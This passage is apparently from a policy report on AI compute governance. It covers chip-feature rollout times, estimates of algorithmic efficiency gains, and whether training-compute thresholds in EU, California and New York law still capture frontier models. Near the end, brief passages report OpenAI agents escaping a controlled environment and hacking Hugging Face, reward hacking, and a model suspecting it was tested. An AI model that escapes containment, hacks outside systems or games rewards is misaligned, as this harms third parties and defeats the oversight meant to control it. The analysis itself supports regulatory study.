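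Growth could also slow further. Epoch AI sees some signs of this in recent sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that a major factory upgrade takes about two years and Meta's Hyperion data centre will take four to five years. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, new chips would take more than four years to reach the share they now reach in two.

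New chips have taken over this quickly before. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022. Two quarters later, the H100 and its version for China accounted for more of the compute Nvidia sold than the previous generation did. By the end of 2023, they made up roughly three quarters of all the compute Nvidia had sold since the start of 2022. Sales were growing unusually fast at the time, and including chips from before 2022 would lower the share somewhat.

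Blackwell took over at a similar pace. Nvidia sold about 200,000 B200s, early Blackwell chips, in the last quarter of 2024. About a year later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that the newer B300 alone made up most of the compute Nvidia was selling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the H100 by then brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue.

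These examples also show that old and new models sell side by side for a while, which the simple calculation ignores. If the share of new sales with the feature rose steadily from zero to 100% over the first year, chips with the feature would provide about 36% of compute after one year, 75% after two and 90% after three. The overlap adds roughly half a year. Delivered chips also sit in storage or half-built data centres before anyone uses them, which adds some further delay.

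The feature also has to be in every company's chips. Nvidia accounted for about two thirds of AI compute in late 2025. If its share of sales stayed the same and no other firm adopted the feature, coverage could not rise much above that. Huawei, which made about 6% of AI chips sold in 2025, is unlikely to follow an American requirement unless China agrees to it.

### Is four years too long?

The four-year estimate makes more sense if the four years begin at tape-out than if they begin when every new chip has the feature. The first sales come about a year after tape-out. If chips with and without the feature are both sold for the next year, coverage reaches 90% three years after the first sales, or about four years after tape-out. If the four years begin only when every new chip has the feature, the estimate looks too long for most purposes. At current growth, coverage would then reach 90%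 in about two years and five months, and 98% in four years.

The time to add to CNAS's development estimate of 18 months to four years therefore depends on where development ends. It is about three years if development ends with chips on sale, and about four if it ends with a finished design. A regulator who needs to cover only half of all compute could subtract more than a year from either figure. The two-year low end in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also looks too short for new silicon, because a year between tape-out and sale leaves almost no time to design the feature and spread it.

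Coverage grows more slowly when measured by number of chips than by compute, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues and total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the number of chips grows only about 1.6-fold a year. After three years, chips without the feature would hold 6% of compute but still make up almost a quarter of all chips, so inspectors would have much more work than the 6% figure suggests.

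### The old chips don't go away

A later start leaves more chips without the feature, even though the percentages in the table stay the same. At 2.6-fold annual growth, world compute will rise from the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025 to about 52 million at the end of 2026. If every chip sold after 2026 had a new security feature, the older chips would fall to 6% of world compute by the end of 2029. Their total capacity would be unchanged, however, and would be enough for 1,300 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each taking about three months.

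If the feature took until the end of 2027 to reach all new chips, the equivalent of about 135 million H100s would lack it. A delay until the end of 2029 would raise that to more than 900 million, although factories and power supplies may well not allow growth to continue that long. For a regulator who wants to rule out secret training, each year of development is much worse than the loss of a year's coverage, because it also adds a large stock of chips that somebody must later track, retrofit or destroy.

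Old chips eventually wear out or become too expensive to run, but estimates of when differ. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that technical analyses put their useful life at one to three years. Epoch AI instead measured the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5. Chips can do other work after that, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that many sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

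How long chips last has little effect on the old chips' share of compute, which is already small after three years, but it has a large effect on how many unprotected chips remain. If every chip failed within three years of its sale, none of the unprotected ones would be left three years after the last was sold. But an owner who wanted to keep some for a secret project could make them last longer by running them lightly or storing them. Old chips would cost more to run than new ones. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, so a cluster of A100s would need about three times the electricity for the same work. That would be a serious disadvantage for a company competing on price but probably a minor one for a government, though a larger power supply is easier to notice.

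Governments could also force owners to replace old chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that rebuilding the computing capacity of major data centres would take perhaps three to five years. Making the chips themselves seems to need less time, because at current growth the industry will make as much compute in the next nine months as it has in its entire history. The expense is a bigger obstacle. Using nine months of output to replace working chips would cost well over a hundred billion dollars and meanwhile stop almost all growth in compute. AI companies would accept this only if governments were extremely worried.

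### Is AI shortening the design cycle?

AI could speed up several stages of chip development. Google has used machine learning since 2020 to arrange parts of its TPUs, and says that the software does in hours what took engineers weeks or months. AI seems even better suited to verification, which involves writing tests and searching for errors in something close to program code. Verification is also the stage where security features need the most extra work. In slides for a hardware security workshop, Leef (2022) described chip designers still integrating systems by hand and running lengthy simulations. The slides also covered work on automating protection against attacks such as extracting secrets, copying chips and inserting malicious circuits.

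Chips sold in 2026 do not yet show a shorter cycle. Nvidia announced in March 2025 that Rubin would arrive in 2026, and it did, but it still took about a year to go from tape-out to sale. Rubin is weak evidence about the newest AI tools, though, because its engineers finished most of the design by mid-2025. If the tools available in 2026 are making design much faster, tape-outs would come earlier first, and the chips on sale would reflect the change a year or more later.

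AI also cannot speed up every stage equally. If a three-year project included 18 months of logic design, verification and layout, and AI halved that time, the project would still take two years and three months, because the factory would need just as long to make the chips and engineers would still have to test the samples. But at 2.6-fold annual growth, a feature that arrived nine months earlier would find half as many unprotected chips already in use.

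## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* every year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*a*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. Barnett reports estimates of *a* for training that range from about 3 to about 60.

Suppose training a model takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, after three years it would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in about four years. If it fell sixteenfold each year, it would be 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which the same 100 chips could perform in under ten days.

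### Catch-up, frontier progress and price

Researchers measure at least three kinds of AI efficiency gain. One is catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Unlike the first developer to reach a capability, followers know that it is achievable, can read about some of the methods, and can train their own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The follower's FLOP count leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model, so distillation can make catch-up appear to need very little compute.

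Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the largest training runs. Researchers measure it by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Usually nobody has trained a model that large with the older methods, so the estimate depends on extrapolation. Frontier models also improve because developers use more compute to train them. If training compute grows *k*-fold in a year and efficiency grows *a*-fold, "effective compute" grows by a factor of *k* × *a*.

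The price of running a model can fall for other reasons, such as cheaper chips or lower profit margins. It can even fall while training compute rises, if a developer trains a small model for much longer than usual to make each answer cheaper. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier developers train on up to 100 times as much data as would make the best use of their training compute, partly to save on inference.

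### Estimates for training

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the standard historical estimate in 2024. They studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. That period ended before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and before developers put much compute into the later stages of training, known as post-training.

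A newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Single benchmarks are poor for measuring long trends because models soon score close to 100% on them. The researchers therefore gave each model one capability score and each benchmark one difficulty score, and fitted both to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve the more its capability exceeds the difficulty. The researchers fitted the scores without using dates or compute, so they could compare the scores with both afterwards.

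The benchmarks test finished models, so this figure includes gains from post-training that the 2024 estimate left out. Its weak point is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill could therefore find that the compute needed for it falls faster or slower than the average.

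The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles. For each of several capability levels, the analysis takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in compute. The median fall across the levels is 16-fold, and a weighted average, with weights the analyst chose by judgement, is 60-fold.

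One objection is that a few wasteful models account for much of the measured fall. If the first model to reach some level used ten times as much compute as it needed, the next ordinary model will look like a tenfold improvement even if methods haven't changed. The objection mainly concerns xAI's Grok models. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the reply is that the compute needed still fell 16-fold to 26-fold a year at three capability levels that include none of the models in question. That seems a good defence of the median, but it doesn't support the 60-fold average.

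A commenter in the same discussion said that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make later models look more capable than they are. The commenter added that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. This is a real gain that a regulator should count, but developers can only introduce reasoning training once, so the years when they did may not be a good guide to later years.

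The MIRI analyst's own forecast was that the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold. The low end of that range is below even the historical estimate, which suggests that no one can predict the rate with much confidence.

### The falling price of running a model

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. In their summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye put this at six times the pace at which computing got cheaper, so most of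 the fall must come from something other than better hardware.

Prices fall at very different rates for new and old capabilities, which the average does not show. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the price of a new capability falls by about 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows after about two years. One case that Tabarrok (2026) picks out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* fits this well. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall, or at least 80-fold a year.

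Estimates from other studies of prices vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work by Epoch AI in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. The paper's own estimate is much closer to 10-fold than to 1,000-fold.

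A lower price doesn't always mean that a model needs fewer chips, because a company can also lower its price by cutting its profit margin. Luna's 725-fold lower price therefore doesn't show that the FLOP per answer fell 725-fold, though lower margins alone are very unlikely to explain so large a price drop.

### Where the gains come from

Developers get more out of each FLOP by improving the training data, the design of the model and the training procedure. Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of the other two improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold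 and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold.

The gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is well below every other estimate. But the experiments used public methods and data, and leading companies probably have better ones. The experiments also covered only pretraining, and the largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. A single H100 could perform 10^19 FLOP in less than ten hours.

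Patel and Han themselves doubt that the split between data and models holds at large scale. Poor text does a lot of harm to a small model because it uses up limited capacity, whereas a large model can take in almost anything useful. They also think efficiency is the wrong way to value much of the work on model design, which mainly let developers use far more compute, for example by keeping training stable on large clusters.

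Much of the recent gain came after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Developers can apply post-training to an existing model, so someone who downloads an open model can get some of these gains without repeating the expensive pretraining.

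### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. In the example, this design might make a training run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

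Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They then removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. These explained less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature less than another tenfold, for a total under 100-fold. Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which all leading language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and accounting for this raised the explained gain to about 6,900-fold.

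This matters for anyone trying to hide a training run, because a hidden cluster is likely to be small. If total progress at small scale was under 100-fold in 11 years, it was only about 1.5-fold a year, and a limit on cluster size would last much longer than the headline estimates imply. But the small-scale rate is best treated as a minimum, because a cluster that escapes monitoring could still be far larger than anything in these experiments. Its owner could also distil a frontier model, or start from an open one, and so benefit indirectly from methods that work only at large scale.

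Scale also affects companies' estimates of their own progress. Davidson guesses that a company estimates how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match its newest model, then divides that by the compute it actually used. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the old methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had tested the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, they might have matched only what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the distortion is small as long as companies measure every few months, because their training runs don't grow much in that time.

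### Is progress speeding up?

In November 2026 OpenAI released unusually direct evidence about pretraining, measured in log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. When a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it hasn't seen, it gives each possible token a probability. If the correct token had probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over the whole text, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use this number as a shared basis for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the post gives values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

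OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the jump does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with much more compute available. On that account, progress was unusually slow before the jump and can't continue at the faster rate. Averaged over the period since GPT-4, log-perplexity fell by roughly 0.04 a year, nearly twice the earlier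 rate.

The measurements may have problems too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also concedes that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

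Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss improvements made after pretraining. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. To estimate how much is missed, Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and listed the omission of reinforcement learning as a drawback of setting limits by loss.

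Broader capability indices apparently don't show the same break for OpenAI. METR's researchers hypothesized in December 2026 that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation of Anthropic in which METR staff examined internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's finished models were improving at about twice their previous pace and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI systems helping with the research.

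Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative.

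Capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so if the doubling is real and only efficiency accelerated, growth in efficiency must have more than doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this growth rate would have to rise by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. Since efficiency gains compound, the factor acts as an exponent, and a rate of 3-fold a year would become 3^2.5 to 3^3, or about 16-fold to 27-fold. For a 1.4-times speedup instead of a doubling, the same reasoning gives 6-fold to 7-fold. Both results assume that capability scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, which nobody has established.

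There are two good reasons to expect something less dramatic. First, the speed-up may have already happened elsewhere in the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar acceleration on three of four measures but none on the fourth, a set of programming tasks that allow few attempts and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models account for the 2024 acceleration and that Anthropic's began improving faster only in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later, in which case there is no reason to expect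 its pace to keep doubling.

The other reason is that research needs chips as well as researchers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute cuts the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI assistance to below half. If Tadepalli is right, chip controls could slow efficiency gains somewhat, although earlier work on compute caps suggests that only very tight controls would slow them dramatically.

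Progress at the frontier has probably sped up, but it is unclear by how much, and there is much less evidence about catch-up. The two may well move together, since followers copy what leaders discover. Better training data was the largest source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments. They relay a suggestion from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test better data by trial and error, so this source of gains may be one of the easiest to automate.

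### Which estimate matters for which control?

The table shows how long the hundredfold safety margin from the earlier example of training outside monitored data centres would last under each estimate.

| Source | What falls | Period | Yearly fall | Time to use up a 100-fold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining compute, small public models | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years |
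| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute | 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given capability score | To 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Roodman | Price of reaching a benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | Training compute, most efficient models | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
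| The same analysis, weighted average | Training compute, most efficient models | 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Most of the spread in the estimates has identifiable causes. Estimates are higher when they use more recent data, include post-training, or track the most efficient model at each capability level instead of a typical one. They are lower when the models are small. Roodman's figure is for money spent on running models, so it applies only to a margin in running costs.

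For a ban on training some dangerous model, the relevant rate is that of catch-up progress, including post-training, at whatever scale a hidden cluster could reach. It makes sense to measure this rate from the most efficient models, because a state or company with limited chips would copy the most efficient methods it could find. Sixfold a year seems reasonable for planning, and 16-fold a year for a stress test. To be useful on the day it was finished, a mechanism that took five years to deploy would need a starting margin of about 240-fold if the rate were threefold a year, about 7,800-fold at sixfold, and about a million-fold at 16-fold.

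As Sastry and colleagues argued, a rule that requires frontier developers to report large training runs can remain effective despite efficiency gains, as long as the leading companies keep increasing the size of their runs. If companies use better methods to save compute instead, their models can fall below a fixed threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, for example, fell below 10^26 FLOP.

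Planning controls on running models requires an estimate of how fast the inference compute needed for a given capability falls. Prices are the best available evidence, but they overstate the fall to the extent that chips get cheaper and profit margins shrink. Controls on running models would have little time to work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that by the end of 2025, open models that ran on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. No proposal for governing data-centre chips covers those cards.

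Operating licences and location checks keep working as efficiency improves, but the number of chips a regulator can safely miss falls. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 1,000 smuggled chips could do two years from now what would take 36,000 of the same chips today.

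## Do compute thresholds and cluster monitoring still catch frontier models?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to identify the AI models that need the most oversight, and some proposed on-chip meters would measure it too. Both approaches depend on training compute being a good guide to what a model can do. Monitoring of large clusters depends on a second assumption, that developers have to train a frontier model in one place, on thousands of chips with very fast links between them. By the end of 2026 the first assumption was seriously in doubt, while the second had held up better, mostly because big companies still find big sites convenient.

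### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for doing so. The Commission can also add models that fall below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

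California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new model above the threshold, and those with revenue over $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can change them.

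California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Training threshold | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the threshold |
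|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025 | European Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | State legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | State legislature |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | None |

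The 2023 order also required reporting of clusters in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster just under the speed limit, running at 30% of its peak, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days. The cluster rule would therefore have been a poor check on developers who failed to report a training run, since they could have finished one quickly on a cluster that nobody had to report.

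Ansari found that the EU and US rules both relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them. On-chip metering could provide one, but it would help only if those figures still identify frontier models.

California may soon rely less on compute thresholds. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and emergency powers to shut models down (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

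### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less compute. Outside estimates had generally been too high. The figures cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

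Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than larger training runs have. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the article, also reports the argument that as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. Such a developer could lead the industry while every model it released fell outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

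The developer may still need many chips. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Much of this compute isn't counted in the total for the finished model. A company could therefore need an enormous data centre to discover a training method that then runs on a small part of it.

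The most capable models could also still be above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" in the disclosure is compatible with the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and uses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 as an illustration. Nesov also suggests that Anthropic may have improved one of its smaller models by using a larger one to train it. If so, the threshold would still cover the larger model, which was the source of some of the smaller model's abilities. That would be useful to a regulator who wants to know which companies are at the frontier, but less useful to one who wants to examine every dangerous model.

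Anthropic has wanted a lower threshold since June 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said the company called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and now recommends 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden other companies.

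McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a gap in California's SB 53 that became visible in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to the severity of the harm instead of training compute, so the incident is weak evidence about the compute threshold. If compute was the reason SB 53 didn't apply, SB 1047 might not have applied either, because it also started at 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 was an earlier and broader bill that Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed.

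### Should the threshold go up or down?

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same capability will take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year. After two years it will take about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

Anthropic proposes cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. If the compute needed for that capability falls sixfold a year, the cut would keep it covered by the law for another log 10 / log 6 years, or about 15 months. If it falls 16-fold a year, the cut would gain only about 10 months. Legislators can easily spend that long on a bill.

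Other experts want to raise the EU's threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to set it at 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly, because the largest training runs have grown so much. That would match the American states' current threshold, which others want to lower to the EU's current level.

The disagreement is mostly about what a threshold is for. A regulator who wants to oversee only the few most advanced models should raise the threshold as frontier training runs grow, or it will cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI also concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. But a regulator worried about one dangerous ability should lower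 the threshold as efficiency improves.

Lowering the threshold also brings in smaller companies. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks objected to a bill circulating in the US Congress, which he said Anthropic had written, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The worry is reasonable, because many startups can raise enough money for a training run of that size. At 30% of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about nine million H100-hours, or roughly $19 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A revenue test like California's would exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, even if one of them trained something dangerous.

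### Why training compute is a weaker guide to capability

If better algorithms made every FLOP more productive by the same amount, regulators could compensate by lowering the threshold on a schedule. Changes in how companies train models are harder to correct for. In an essay written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explains that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, and that larger runs reliably produced stronger models. Companies have since added several other training stages, which improve models by very different amounts per FLOP.

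Reinforcement learning is the most important of these. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model from GPT-4o with extra training that used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. With this training and a long time to think, the model's score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Ten per cent more compute will rarely move a model across a legal threshold, so a model can become much more capable without any change in its legal status.

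A model with more pretraining can be less capable. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI scaled up pretraining, predicted text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 compared with 0.902. But 机器之心 reports that it scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan uses this example to argue against limits based on loss, because such a limit would restrict GPT-4.5 before o3. A limit on pretraining compute would have much the same problem.

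Counting reinforcement learning in the total, as SB 53 does, helps only partly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies were increasing compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. A developer that uses very large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning will eventually cross the threshold. But the count weights a FLOP of pretraining and a FLOP of reinforcement learning equally, even though one may add far more capability than the other.

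If the threshold is a hard cap rather than a reporting trigger, this difference could also change how companies train. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push them towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models that went through post-training together, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan acknowledges that this is early evidence, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. A cap on total FLOP would create a weaker form of this incentive, because companies would have reason to use their limited compute on whatever adds the most capability per FLOP.

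Distillation causes a different kind of undercounting, because regulators typically count the compute used to train the "student" model but not its "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Meta also used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones. A regulator could in principle add the two models' compute together when one company owns both, but a company that distills a competitor's model may not know how much compute went into training it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering some distilled models based on the cost of the distillation. Negotiations with the governor later brought the law closer to California's.

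Companies also use existing models to write training data. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft used the equivalent of about 25% of phi-4's pretraining compute to generate synthetic data for it, an unusually high share. The EU counts such compute but the 2023 US order did not, so the same model could have had a different total under each. Even the EU's method may miss a lot of compute. For example, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2 had models create whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Companies also train separate reward models to judge answers during reinforcement learning, and existing rules generally leave out that compute too.

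Training compute thresholds don't measure the improvements users can get after training by letting a model run for longer on a problem (inference-time compute) or giving it tools. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with tools than without them, and Claude Code, which makes Claude models much better at programming by connecting them to other software. Even if a developer reports its training FLOP correctly and a regulator verifies the number, it will omit these later gains, which can be what makes a system dangerous.

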